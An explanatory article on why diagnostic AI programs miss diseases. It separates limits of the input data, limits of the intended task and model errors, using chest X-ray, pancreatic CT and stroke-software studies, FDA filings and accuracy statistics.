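# Testing medical AI for diseases its input data cannot show

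## What a diagnostic AI system receives, and three ways it can miss a disease

A diagnostic AI system is a computer program that takes a patient's medical data and reports whether the data show signs of disease. Its modality is the kind of data it receives, such as chest X-rays, mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), or electrical tracings of the heartbeat. Doctors use these programs to sort urgent scans from routine ones, point out suspicious areas on an image, and screen people who feel well. Every such program sometimes fails to flag a patient who is ill. The reason for the failure determines whether developers can fix the program or the patient needs a different test.

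A small commercial product shows the range. The Indian company Qure.ai makes qXR-PTX-PE, a program that analyses chest X-rays of adults for two conditions. One is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall. The other is pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid in the same space. The FDA, the US agency that regulates medical devices, cleared the program for sale in August 2023. (The "PE" in the name stands for pleural effusion. Doctors commonly use the same two letters for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, which the program does not look for.)

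Suppose three patients with chest pain come to an emergency department. Each has a chest X-ray, and the program analyses all three and flags nothing.

The first patient is a woman with a clot in her lung arteries. *Suspected Pulmonary Embolism* (2022), the American College of Radiology's guideline on which scan to order, calls chest radiography "very limited" for this disease, though it may reveal a pneumothorax or pneumonia. According to Ost, in *Chest Radiographs in Acute PE*, the American Thoracic Society's guideline also concluded that a chest X-ray can neither establish nor exclude a clot. Her X-ray may show an enlarged heart or some fluid, but plenty of people without a clot have those too. A CT of the lung arteries does show clots. Staff inject an iodine dye and time the scan for when it fills those arteries, so that a clot appears as a gap in the dye. The program missed her disease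 because the data it received held little or no trace of it. This kind of miss is called a modality limit.

The next patient is a man who fell off a ladder and broke a rib. His chest X-ray may well contain what a doctor needs, since the American College of Radiology's *Rib Fractures* rates a chest X-ray "usually appropriate" as the first image when a doctor suspects a broken rib. But Qure.ai did not design qXR-PTX-PE to report broken ribs, and the system's official description excludes every anomaly other than its two target conditions. This is a task limit, meaning that the data may show the disease but the system was not designed to look for it.

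The last patient is a student with a small pneumothorax, a thin strip of air at the top of one lung. A radiologist who looks closely can see it on the X-ray, so the data show the disease. The program was designed to find pneumothorax but failed to flag the scan, which makes this miss a model error.

Qure.ai did not design the program to look for clots either, so the woman's missed clot could pass for a task limit. But if Qure.ai added rib fractures to the list and trained the program on them, the program could start to catch many of them. If it added clots, the program would still have only the X-ray, which is a poor guide to clots. Anyone sorting a miss should therefore check the data first, then the task, and only then the model. The cause can also differ between cases of the same disease. Some rib fractures do not show on a chest X-ray at all, and a program that misses one of those has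 run into a modality limit even if its makers trained it on thousands of broken ribs.

### What would cure each miss

More or better training data may fix a model error. GE has described how an early version of its own pneumothorax program mistook the air between a patient's arm and body for a collapsed lung. The program learned the difference after the developers improved the annotation (the marking-up of the training images). This example comes from the developer and is a false alarm rather than a miss, but a miss can happen the same way, when the image contains the necessary information and the program has not yet learned to use it.

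The man with the broken rib needs a product that checks for more kinds of findings, and Qure.ai now has one. The FDA (2026) cleared its qXR-Detect in January. AuntMinnie's *Qure.ai secures FDA clearance for chest x-ray CAD software* lists the program's six groups of findings: lung, pleura (the lining around the lung), the heart and the middle of the chest, bone, hardware such as implanted devices, and everything else. Having a bone group doesn't guarantee that the program detects any particular fracture. Even broad products have limits, since a plain chest X-ray has more than 100 potential findings, according to Amit Gupta, a chest radiologist in Cleveland quoted on qXR-Detect in Imaging Technology News (2026).

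Neither remedy would help the woman with the clot, because no training can recover information that the picture does not contain. She needs other data, which need not come from another picture. Doctors usually start with a clinical score, based on symptoms and history, and a blood test called D-dimer. For a stable patient with a low or intermediate clinical likelihood of a clot, the American College of Radiology panel considers a scan unnecessary if the D-dimer result is normal. Other patients commonly go on to have the CT with dye. A hospital that mistook her case for a model error would ask the supplier for an update and wait for it, even though it could not fix the problem.

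Whether a missed disease is a task limit or a model error depends on the intended use the maker has set for the product. Each cleared product has an official statement of this use, which says what the device is for, on which patients and on which data. The statement for qXR-PTX-PE names pneumothorax without a minimum size, so missing the student's thin strip of air counts as an error. Other makers were more cautious. Innolitics, a firm that republishes FDA filings, reproduces the statement for AIMI-Triage CXR PTX, which covers only "moderate to large sized pneumothorax", so the same miss by that program would be a task limit. ClearRead Xray Pneumothorax has a cut-off of 5 mm, also according to Innolitics. "Small" has no settled meaning either. In the filing for CXRDetectAI, which the FDA (2026) cleared in July, the maker counted every pneumothorax under 3 cm as small.

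A maker can therefore reclassify errors as task limits by narrowing the statement, without helping any patient. Anyone comparing two products' errors needs to read both statements first.

### From picture to flag

qXR-PTX-PE takes a frontal chest X-ray in DICOM, the standard file format for medical images. The maker lists no other input, such as symptoms, pulse or blood tests. An emergency doctor looking at the same X-ray also knows that the woman is short of breath and that her heart is racing, and may suspect a clot for those reasons even though the image itself gives no reason to.

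Besides images, modalities include electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity), readings from a wrist sensor, the laboratory values and diagnosis codes in a patient's record, and the free text of a doctor's notes. The three causes of missed disease apply to all of them. For example, a program that works only from written notes cannot find a disease whose signs nobody asked about or wrote down.

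Developers have to train the program before it can interpret its input. The maker of Annalise Enterprise, an Australian chest X-ray program, described this process in a summary that the FDA (2025) published with its clearance. The program uses a convolutional neural network, which picks out visual patterns by passing many small filters over an image. Its developers trained it on more than 750,000 chest X-ray studies that radiologists had labelled for the presence of the findings of interest. In training, a computer gradually adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs come close to the labels. What the finished program can report therefore depends on what the images contained and what the radiologists were asked to label. Annalise Enterprise covers five findings: pneumothorax, tension pneumothorax (in which the trapped air builds up pressure in the chest), pleural effusion, free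 air in the abdomen, and compression fractures of the spine. It may flag a crushed vertebra but miss a broken rib in the same image.

For each finding, the network outputs a score that rises with the strength of the patterns it has learned to associate with that finding. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the program flags the scan when the score reaches it. The Annalise summary lists several thresholds for each finding. With the pneumothorax threshold at 0.200, the program flagged 97.1% of the scans that had a pneumothorax and 11.8% of those that did not. Raising the threshold to 0.400, with the same network and scans, lowered those figures to 90.7% and 3.3%, so the program raised fewer false alarms but missed more cases.

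Lowering the threshold can therefore catch some cases like the student's, but it also causes more false alarms. It would not help detect the woman's clot. If it changed her result at all, the system would flag her for a collapsed lung that she does not have.

The form of the flag varies. qXR-PTX-PE, Annalise Enterprise and CXRDetectAI are all triage software, which, according to the FDA's *Product Classification*, helps prioritize time-sensitive images for review. Such software flags suspicious scans so that doctors can read them sooner, and its makers do not offer it for diagnosis. CXRDetectAI tags each X-ray "critical" or "routine" and marks nothing on the original image. With only these two tags, a doctor cannot tell a scan that fell just short of the threshold from one that scored close to zero. Other programs give more detail. GE's pneumothorax program, in the description that Innolitics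 reproduces, marks the suspected spot with an overlay and displays the algorithm's confidence in the finding, while qXR-Detect highlights suspicious regions.

An unflagged result means only that the score for each finding on the program's list stayed below its threshold. The woman with the clot had correctly low scores for collapsed lung and fluid, but no part of the output concerned her arteries. The man's scores were also correctly low, but no part of the output concerned his rib. Only the student had a score that was low when it should have been high. All three patients still get the same result, which would read "routine" under CXRDetectAI's labels.

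Qure.ai states in its filing that it does not intend qXR-PTX-PE to rule out even its two target conditions. An unflagged scan goes to the ordinary queue, where a doctor reads it as before. Annalise Enterprise never lowers a scan's existing priority, according to its maker's filing.

### Counting hits and misses

Testers measure a program's performance against a reference standard, which is their method of deciding who really has the disease. For qXR-PTX-PE, Qure.ai collected 613 chest X-rays from American hospitals, and three chest radiologists, each with at least ten years of experience, determined which X-rays showed a pneumothorax. Qure.ai's summary, which the FDA published, gives enough figures to fill in the whole table of outcomes.

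| | Pneumothorax present | Pneumothorax absent |
|---|---|---|
| Program flagged the scan | 190 | 15 |
| Program did not flag the scan | 11 | 397 |
| Total | 201 | 412 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, here 190 out of 201, or 94.5%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test does not flag, here 397 out of 412, or 96.4%. The false alarm rate is the share of people without the disease whom the test flags, here 15 out of 412, or 3.6%. It equals one minus the specificity.

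Each of these measures uses only one column, so none of them depends on how many ill patients the testers included. That makes them convenient for comparing programs, but they leave out the residual risk a doctor would like to know, which is the chance that an unflagged patient has the disease. This risk also depends on how common the disease is among the doctor's patients, which can't be inferred from a collection in which a third of the scans show a pneumothorax.

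Sensitivity is also an average over the cases the testers gathered. The test set for CXRDetectAI contained 190 scans with a pneumothorax, 167 large and 23 small by the maker's 3 cm rule. A program that caught every large one and missed every small one would still have a sensitivity of 88% on that set. Readers can see such a gap only if the maker reports the two sizes separately, as it did here.

In the qXR-PTX-PE table, the student belongs in the lower left cell, among the 11 misses. The woman with the clot and the man with the broken rib have no pneumothorax, so they belong in the lower right, with the 397 scans that the program handled correctly. Both would raise its specificity. That calculation is correct because the table covers only pneumothorax, and the program was right that neither patient had one. Counting the clot as a miss would require a second table with a column for patients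 who have a pulmonary embolism, and a method other than the chest X-ray to identify those patients.

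## Why some diseases leave no usable trace in the data

The woman's clot barely showed on her chest X-ray because clotted and flowing blood absorb X-rays almost equally. An X-ray detector measures how much of the beam gets through the body at each point, so it can show a disease only if the disease changes that amount. Other modalities measure other quantities, such as reflected light or voltage, and for each there are diseases that barely affect the measurement.

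### The physical causes

A tumour in a dense breast is hard to see for the same reason as the clot. Tumours and glandular tissue both look white on a mammogram, while fat looks dark, so a tumour stands out more in a fatty breast. In *Strengths and challenges of the artificial intelligence*, Mansour, Soliman and colleagues (2022) cite an earlier study in which mammography had a sensitivity of 84.5% in less dense breasts and 65.8% in dense ones. They also ran a commercial AI program on the mammograms of 3,300 women with dense breasts. The program missed 254 of 2,169 cancers. Doctors who had both ultrasound images and the mammograms missed 28, but they raised 530 false alarms, compared with 162 for the program. Ultrasound forms its picture from echoes, and a tumour can reflect sound differently from the surrounding glandular tissue even where both absorb X-rays alike. A better program would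 probably have found some of the 254 missed cancers on the same mammograms.

Dense tissue also hides tumours by lying in front of them or behind. Each point in a mammogram or chest X-ray combines the absorption of all the tissue the beam crossed. A lung cancer behind the heart removes the same fraction of the beam as it would elsewhere in the lung, but the heart absorbs so much of the rest that few X-ray photons reach the detector there. Random variation in their number can then hide the difference the tumour makes. CT avoids this by measuring the chest from many angles and computing thin slices, in which the heart and the tumour appear side by side.

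Photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, record colour and brightness but not thickness. Diabetes can make the centre of the retina swell with fluid, which thickens it towards the camera. A photograph may show yellowish deposits from leaking vessels, but some swollen retinas have none. Optical coherence tomography, a scan that uses reflected light to show the retina in cross-section, measures the thickness directly, so one trial of a retinal AI program used these scans to decide who had swelling.

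Sometimes the scan does not include the diseased tissue. A chest CT ends somewhere in the upper abdomen and may cut off part of the pancreas. In *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning*, Cao, Xia and colleagues (2023) collected chest CTs from 63 patients with the most common kind of pancreatic cancer. For 67% of these patients, the scan did not cover the whole tumour. Their program, PANDA, still flagged 75% of the patients whose tumour lay completely outside the scan, using indirect signs such as a widened pancreatic duct, which often accompanies a tumour. This shows that a scan can miss the tumour and still contain evidence of it, although the 75% comes from at most 42 patients.

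A scan can also be taken too early to show the disease. In a stroke from a blocked brain artery, the tissue without blood supply slowly takes up water and darkens on CT, but in the first hours the change may be too faint to see. The clot may appear as a bright streak inside the artery, called the hyperdense artery sign. *AI Decision Support for Emergency Triage of Large Vessel Occlusion* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a pooled sensitivity of about 52% for this sign, so it misses nearly half of these patients.

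For cancer the same problem lasts months or years. In September 2026 Alibaba's research institute, the Damo Academy, announced a program that detects cancer of the oesophagus (the gullet) on chest CTs taken without dye. According to the developer's own figures, reported by the Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技 in *阿里达摩院发布食管癌AI模型* (2026), the program found 90% of cancers but only 52.5% of precancerous lesions, at a specificity of 99.2%. The program and the kind of scan were the same for both, so the drop must come from the earlier disease, which leaves a trace that is fainter or that the program has learned less well.

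An electrocardiogram can miss a disease if it records the heart's electrical activity along too few directions. The standard hospital version uses electrodes on the limbs and chest to record 12 leads, each along a different direction. A smartwatch usually records one, from arm to arm. A heart attack in the lower wall of the heart mostly changes the leads that point towards the feet, so the arm-to-arm tracing may look nearly normal.

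Written notes lose information when the writer leaves something out. Suppose a doctor sees a patient with a fever, and her notes do not mention the patient's neck, which is often stiff in meningitis. She may have bent the neck and found no stiffness, or she may never have checked. The notes are identical in both cases, so a program that receives only the notes cannot tell which happened.

### A limit that applies to every program

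However complicated a program is, it divides all possible inputs into those it flags and those it doesn't. Its sensitivity is the probability that it flags an ill person's data, and its false alarm rate is the probability that it flags a healthy person's data.

If one form of a disease leaves no trace in the data, the data of patients who have it follow exactly the same distribution as the data of healthy people. Whichever inputs a program flags, it is then as likely to flag one of these patients as a healthy person. A program with a false alarm rate of 10% will flag 10% of these patients, by chance. If its makers lower the threshold until it flags half of them, it will also flag half of the healthy people.

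Most diseases leave some trace in the data, and the total variation distance measures how much. *Binary Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022) uses the standard definition. For any set of possible inputs, there is a probability that a patient's data fall in the set and a probability that a healthy person's data do. The distance is the largest difference between these two probabilities over all such sets. It is 0 when the two groups' data have the same distribution and 1 when the groups never produce the same input.

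The inputs that a program flags are one such set. Therefore:

sensitivity − false alarm rate ≤ total variation distance

*High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) gives an equivalent form, in which sensitivity plus specificity minus one is a lower bound on the total variation distance.

An invented scan that can look only three ways makes this concrete.

| Appearance of the scan | Healthy people | Patients with the hidden form |
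|---|---|---|
| Clear | 70% | 55% |
| Hazy | 25% | 30% |
| Streaked | 5% | 15% |

A program that flags hazy and streaked scans catches 45% of the patients and wrongly flags 30% of the healthy people. No other choice of scans gives a difference larger than these 15 points, so the distance is 0.15. If a hospital requires a specificity of 90%, which means a false alarm rate of 10%, sensitivity can be at most 25%, which is the false alarm rate plus 15 points. Any program will then miss at least 75 of every 100 patients with this form, no matter who built it or how many scans they trained it on. If the hospital requires a specificity of 99%, sensitivity can be at most 16%.

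A real program may not reach the ceiling. In the invented example, the best a program can do at 90% specificity is to flag every streaked scan and a random fifth of the hazy ones, which catches only 21% of the patients.

A distance of 0.15 gives a program little to go on when sorting patients from healthy people. For equal numbers of each, *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) gives the lowest possible error rate as one half minus half the distance. Here that is 42.5%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

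Sharpening or enlarging an image doesn't raise the limit on how well a program can detect a disease, because that limit already accounts for any processing of the input. New data, such as a scan with injected dye, an ECG with more leads or a blood test, can raise the limit because patients with and without the disease may differ far more in the new data than in the old.

Testers can't calculate the distance directly for a real disease, because nobody can write down the distribution of all possible CT scans. But they can use the inequality to find a minimum for it. If a program reaches a sensitivity of 60% with a false alarm rate of 15%, the distance between the two groups it was tested on must be at least 0.45, give or take sampling error. One good result is enough to refute the claim that a disease leaves no trace in a modality. A poor result proves much less, because a better program might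 succeed on the same data. Repeated failures by strong programs with plenty of training data make the claim more plausible but cannot prove it.

### Signals that human readers miss

A disease is occult on a modality when the patient has it but expert readers cannot see it there. This definition depends on what readers can see, so the data may still hold a trace that they miss. Researchers have tested this possibility on CT scans taken without dye, for blocked brain arteries and pancreatic cancer.

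A large-vessel occlusion is a blockage of one of the brain's main arteries. Doctors normally confirm it with CT angiography, in which dye fills the arteries, usually after a plain CT. Rai and colleagues (2025) ran Brainomix's commercial software on the plain CTs of 612 American patients with suspected stroke and checked the results against CT angiography. According to the counts that Zhou and colleagues reproduce, the software flagged 204 of the 304 patients with an occlusion (67%) and 23 of the 308 without one (7%). By the inequality above, the distance between the two groups is at least about 0.60, far from zero.

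Experts also read the plain CTs of 227 of these patients. They found 55 of the 113 occlusions, with 6 false alarms, while the software found 78, with 11 false alarms. For the other 385 patients, the researchers tested the software with a bedside score of stroke severity added to the scan. False alarms fell from 12 to 2 and detected occlusions from 126 to 124, so the score made a flag more reliable but did not help the software find more occlusions.

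Zhou and colleagues pooled this study with nine others, for a total of 3,632 patients. Software that used only the plain CT had a sensitivity of 78%, compared with 62% for expert readers, at about the same specificity. They rate the certainty of that comparison as low. All ten studies used existing scans, and typically about half of the patients had an occlusion, a much higher share than an emergency department would see.

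Experts who find half of the occlusions on a plain CT evidently see some sign of them, and a program might beat them just by checking the visible signs more thoroughly. A harder test uses only patients in whom readers see nothing. *Automated detection of hyperdense artery sign on non-contrast CT* (Tsuji, Ishii and colleagues, 2026) included 30 patients with a confirmed occlusion but no visible bright streak in the artery. The program flagged 18 of them (60%), compared with 7 of 54 control patients (13%). With only 30 patients, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 42% to 75%, but even 42% is well above the rate in controls. The program missed the other 12, and Tsuji and colleagues, some of whom work for Fujifilm, warn that doctors must not use a negative result to rule out an occlusion.

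PANDA, the more striking case, looks for pancreatic cancer on CT scans taken without dye. Radiologists usually use dye, and Cao and colleagues write that finding the cancer without it "has long been considered impossible". Nobody could reliably outline the tumours on plain scans, so they collected patients who had had both kinds of scan, and a radiologist outlined each tumour on the scan with dye. A computer then aligned the two scans and copied the outline onto the plain one, so the network could learn from plain scans with the tumours marked. Tissue from surgery confirmed the diseased cases, and two years of follow-up confirmed the normal ones.

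The researchers then gave 291 plain scans to PANDA and to 33 radiologists and residents (doctors still in training). PANDA recognised 92.6% of the cancers, with a specificity of 97.3%. The readers recognised about 58% of the cancers on average, 34.1 percentage points lower than PANDA, and their specificity was 6.3 points lower. PANDA also recognised more cancers from the plain scans alone than 15 pancreas specialists did using both the plain scans and the scans with dye.

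The reader average of 58% also means that the task wasn't impossible for people, although some residents recognised only 17% to 35% of the cancers. The readers knew they were looking for pancreatic disease, and 60% of the patients had it, which made the task easier than it would be for a radiologist reading a plain CT for another reason.

Cao and colleagues suggest that PANDA outperformed radiologists because radiologists never get systematic training on plain scans labelled from better ones, and because computers are more sensitive than human eyes to slight differences in grey. But PANDA did relatively poorly on neuroendocrine tumours, a rarer type, and the researchers suspect that it mainly missed those with very low contrast on the plain scan.

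They also ran PANDA on past scans from 16,420 consecutive patients at one hospital, 44 of whom had the common form of pancreatic cancer. It detected 95.5% of those cancers at a specificity of 99.8%. According to The New York Times' *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China*, a hospital in Ningbo began using the program on current patients in a clinical trial in November 2024 and had run more than 180,000 CTs through it by January 2026. The Decoder's *AI tool catches pancreatic cancer in routine scans before symptoms appear* reports that it found about two dozen cancers, 14 of them early. The program raised 1,400 alerts, of which only about 300 needed follow-up. Rock-Torcivia (2026) explains in *AI tool used to detect pancreatic cancer in routine CT scans* that inflammation of the pancreas causes many of the false alerts because it changes the texture of the tissue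 much as a tumour does. Diane Simeone, a pancreatic surgeon in San Diego, told reporters that well-trained radiologists should have spotted some of the tumours without help.

*AI医生的“全科时代”来了* (夏, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report that appears to rely on the developer, gives a much higher later count of 84 pancreatic cancers, 43 of them early, in more than 240,000 CTs by early August 2026. At the January rate, 240,000 scans would have turned up about 32 cancers, so the two counts were probably made under different rules for crediting cancers to the program. Sensitivity cannot be calculated from either count without the number of cancers missed. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a review of the field, reports no study showing that such programs lead to earlier diagnosis or longer survival in practice.

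The follow-up therefore doesn't establish whether patients benefit. But the tests against pathology had already refuted the old opinion that plain CT cannot show pancreatic cancer. Mammograms may likewise show some cancers that readers considered occult, since AI programs have marked the site of some of them.

Expert claims about what a modality can show should be treated as hypotheses. They are usually good ones because they rest on long experience, but that experience is limited to what people can see. This applies to the guideline that calls the chest X-ray "very limited" for a clot in the lung. Researchers could test it by training a program on chest X-rays from patients whose CT with dye did or did not show a clot, then measuring how far the program's sensitivity exceeds its false alarm rate in new patients. Until a program does well on such a test, a hospital should assume that the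 guideline is right.

### Shortcuts that imitate a hidden signal

A good result can also be false, because programs learn any pattern that separates the ill from the healthy in their training data, even one that has nothing to do with the disease. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut.

Suppose a disease leaves no trace on a scan. Researchers gather their patients mainly from a specialist hospital and their healthy volunteers mainly from a screening clinic, and the two places use different scanners. Say 80% of the patients and 30% of the volunteers were scanned on scanner A, whose images have a slightly different grain. A program that flags every image with that grain has a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 30%. Both rates are correct for these images, but the 50-point difference comes from the scanners, though it could be mistaken for a strong hidden signal of the disease.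 In a hospital with only one of the scanners, the program would flag everyone or no one, depending on whether it was scanner A or B.

A shortcut is especially hard to catch when the disease is supposed to be invisible. A radiologist can check a program's finding of a broken rib by looking at the rib, but if the finding depends on something no reader can see, the radiologist can't tell a real signal from a false one by looking at the image.

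One way to search for shortcuts is to remove the part of the image that should matter. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) blacked out a box covering the lungs in a large public collection of chest X-rays and trained networks on what was left. With the lungs hidden, the networks reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia and between 0.85 and 0.93 for fluid around the lungs. The AUC is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple model given only each patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray averaged 0.60 and 0.72 respectively, so those facts alone don't account for the result.

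Some of the remaining signal may come from the disease itself, since fluid can spread beyond the blacked-out area. But networks trained on complete images also did better on images without lungs than on images of the lungs alone, which is hard to explain unless they relied partly on something else. The same test was more reassuring for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. With the disc blacked out, performance on retinal photographs fell to about chance.

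The widened duct that revealed tumours outside the CT scan is an indirect sign but not a shortcut, because the cancer causes it and it will be there in the next patient too. A chest drain can act as a shortcut for detecting a collapsed lung, since doctors insert one to treat the condition. Earlier studies that Sourget and colleagues cite found that drains affect how programs classify X-rays for collapsed lungs. A program that has learned to recognise drains will do well on patients who already have a diagnosis, but may fail on the student with the thin strip of air, who has no drain because nobody has found the problem yet.

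Researchers can make shortcuts less likely by how they collect their scans. Cao and colleagues trained PANDA on patients and controls with similar scan settings, including slice thickness and radiation dose, so that the network could not use the settings to separate the two groups. The 16,420 consecutive patients are a further check, because ill and healthy people were scanned at the same hospital during routine care. PANDA also performed well at nine other centres, in China, Taiwan and the Czech Republic. Differences between scanners are very unlikely to explain all of these results.

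The evidence for the stroke program is weaker on this point. Tsuji and colleagues tested it on 226 consecutive patients at a single hospital, where it kept a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 83%. They also asked ten doctors to read scans with and without its marks, to check that it was responding to real clots, but they left out the occlusions without a visible streak. For the 18 occlusions that the program flagged although readers saw nothing, it is still unclear whether it had detected the clot, early damage in the surrounding brain, or something unrelated to the stroke.

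## Diseases outside the task: the case of stroke software

Many hospitals run stroke software on CT angiography rather than plain CT. The dye used in this scan makes a blocked artery appear to stop short, and a trained reader can usually see where. When the software raises no alert for such a patient, the cause can be a task limit, meaning that the scan shows the blockage but the maker did not design the software to check that artery.

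### Which arteries, and what sets off an alert

Blood reaches the brain through four arteries in the neck. The two internal carotid arteries supply the front and sides of the brain, and each splits into a middle and an anterior cerebral artery. The two vertebral arteries run up the back of the neck and join to form the basilar artery, which feeds the brainstem and then splits into the posterior cerebral arteries. Doctors number the segments of each artery outwards. M1 is the trunk of the middle cerebral artery, M2 its first branches and M3 the branches after those. A blockage near a trunk is called a large-vessel occlusion, and one further out is called a medium-vessel occlusion. Doctors can often remove a large clot through a catheter. This treatment, called thrombectomy, works better the sooner it starts.

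RAPID LVO, one of the simpler programs, relies mainly on the density of dye-filled vessels, according to *Impact of an automated large vessel occlusion detection tool on clinical workflow*. A clot in M1 keeps dye out of the branches beyond it, so the program raises an alert when the density falls below a threshold. The Israeli company Aidoc instead trained a neural network on scans labelled by whether they showed a blockage.

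The alert goes to whoever the hospital has signed up. The first such product, ContaCT by the American company Viz.ai, sends a text notification to a specialist in the blood vessels of the brain, according to the FDA. At the hospital that tested RAPID LVO, the radiologist, the stroke neurologist and the doctor who removes clots could see its results on their phones. Aidoc's program takes about a minute to post a pop-up with a small grey preview. The preview does not mark the suspected spot, and its caption warns against using it for diagnosis.

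According to Aidoc's filing for its latest version, which the FDA cleared in May 2026, every scan stays in the radiologist's queue, as with the chest X-ray programs. An unflagged scan may still wait a little longer if flagged scans move ahead of it.

The products differ a good deal in the arteries they cover.

| Program | Arteries covered |
|---|---|
| Aidoc BriefCase, cleared June 2022 | M1 only |
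| RAPID LVO | Internal carotid inside the skull, M1 |
| CINA-LVO | Upper end of the internal carotid, M1, M2 |
| Aidoc BriefCase, cleared October 2022 and May 2026 | Internal carotid, basilar, the first two stretches of each cerebral artery and the start of the third, last stretch of the vertebral |

Innolitics reproduces the statement for the M1-only version. In a hospital using that version, a blocked basilar artery would trigger an alert only by accident. Four months later, Aidoc had clearance for a program that uses the same kind of scan and covers the basilar artery and much else.

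### The FDA's letter to hospitals

In April 2022 the FDA wrote to American health care providers because information from real-world use suggested that they might not know what these programs were for. The letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), warned that misuse could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death, but gave no count of patients harmed.

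In its letter, the FDA reminded doctors that the programs only prioritize scans and cannot replace a radiologist's reading. A patient whose scan is not flagged may still have a blocked large artery. The FDA added that makers may not have designed or tested a program for all the arteries in the brain, and told doctors to check the labelling or ask the maker which ones the program covers.

The way alerts arrive may encourage the misunderstanding. The American College of Radiology (2023) pointed out that doctors often see the result on the software manufacturer's phone app before a radiologist has checked it, with little or no warning that it is for triage only. A team that treats an alert as a diagnosis may also treat the absence of an alert as a diagnosis, especially at night when no expert is there to read the scan.

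In July 2023 the FDA added a new study to the letter and left its recommendations unchanged. The study, *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Triage and Notification* (Kunst, Gupta and colleagues, 2024, first published online in 2023), tested two cleared programs at two American stroke centres and compared the results with the makers' own figures. According to the College's summary, sensitivity was similar to the makers' figures for the internal carotid and M1, but lower for M2 and all the other branches examined. In quite a few cases the program could not interpret the scan.

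### Accuracy by artery

A single sensitivity figure does not show these differences. According to Innolitics, Viz.ai tested ContaCT on 300 scans from two American sites and reported a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 89.6%. How close a hospital comes to that sensitivity depends on where its patients' clots are.

A network of hospitals later ran the same product, by then called Viz LVO, on 1,822 consecutive scans for suspected stroke between May 2019 and October 2020. Sensitivity was 93.8% for blockages at the top of the internal carotid or in M1. It fell to 74.6% with M2 included, because the program detected only 49% of M2 blockages. Radiologists found 190 blockages in total, but 48 were in other arteries, and neither sensitivity figure includes those. If the program flagged none of the 48, it detected about 56% of all 190.

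Sriwastwa, Aziz and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of An Automated Algorithm in Large and Medium Vessel Occlusion Detection*, did include the arteries at the back. They studied 3,576 patients whose scans Viz.ai's software had analysed at one American stroke centre between March 2020 and February 2023, and took the radiologists' reports as correct. Of these patients, 616 had a blockage. Sensitivity was 91% for blockages in the large arteries at the front, 73% when the basilar and vertebral arteries were added, and 65% for the large arteries at the front together with all medium ones. Specificity was 92% or 93% throughout.

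The drop from 91% to 73% is consistent with a fifth of the large blockages being at the back and the program finding none of them. If more than a fifth were at the back, the program found some. Differences in definitions also affect any comparison with Aidoc's numbers. Sriwastwa and colleagues count the last stretch of the vertebral artery as large and the first stretch of the posterior cerebral artery as medium, while Aidoc counts the vertebral stretch as medium and the posterior cerebral stretch as large.

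CINA-LVO is the clearest example of how equally poor results can have different causes. *Evaluation of CINA® LVO artificial intelligence software* reports a test on 400 patients with 221 large-vessel occlusions in total. The program's manual covers only the front of the brain, but the researchers also included the back because blockages there matter to patients.

| Site of the blockage | Within the intended use? | Sensitivity |
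|---|---|---|
| M1 | Yes | 87% |
| Internal carotid, clot extending into its branches | Yes | 84% |
| Internal carotid, clot below the branches | Yes | 0% |
| M2, near end | Yes | 13% |
| M2, far end | Yes | 0% |
| Arteries at the back | No | 0% |

The program missed every blockage in the far end of the M2 segment of the middle cerebral artery, which it covers according to its manual. It also missed every blockage in the arteries at the back of the brain, but detecting those is outside its task.

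Few researchers have tested the software on the back of the brain. *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion*, a meta-analysis, found five studies that reported results by site, and only one of them, the CINA study, covered the back. Because it had few such patients, the true sensitivity there could be as high as about 20%. Researchers have tested M2 more often. *Use of artificial intelligence in the management of stroke*, a review, cites a pooled sensitivity of 64% and specificity of 97% for M2, all from retrospective studies.

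### Results from 2026

The best recent evidence concerns Aidoc's wider program. In *Commercial AI Model Diagnostic Accuracy for Intracranial Large- and Medium-Vessel Occlusion*, Andersson, Hansen and Wassélius (2026) examined 3,031 CT angiograms taken between March and July 2024 in a region with ten hospitals. The program produced a valid result for 2,804 scans, 224 of which showed a blockage. Only six of those 224 were outside the intended use, so with the longer list of arteries, almost no blockages fell outside the program's task.

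Within the intended use, the program found 178 of 218 blockages (82%), and radiologists found 177 in their routine reports. The program found 93% of large blockages and 76% of medium ones, compared with 87% and 79% for the radiologists. Neither difference was statistically significant. The program also found blockages in 42 scans where radiologists had missed them, and it raised 11 false alerts. These sensitivities are probably somewhat too high, because experts reread only the scans that the program or the report had marked as positive or doubtful.

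Adding medium arteries to the list therefore cut the miss rate from nearly 100% to about one in four, which is still far too high to rule out a blockage. Results in Aidoc's latest filing are similar. On scans that capture the dye at several moments, sensitivity for large and medium blockages combined was 81.4%, with a plausible range of 72% to 89%. The algorithm is the same one the FDA first cleared in October 2022.

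Other vendors also claim progress on smaller arteries. Dorochowicz, Kacała and colleagues (2026) reviewed 29 studies of four commercial platforms in *Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence*. They found sensitivities of 78% to 97% for large blockages near the trunk, but results varied more for blockages further out and at the back of the brain. They note that RapidAI's reports of better detection there come mainly from the company's own material, and advise caution until independent researchers confirm them.

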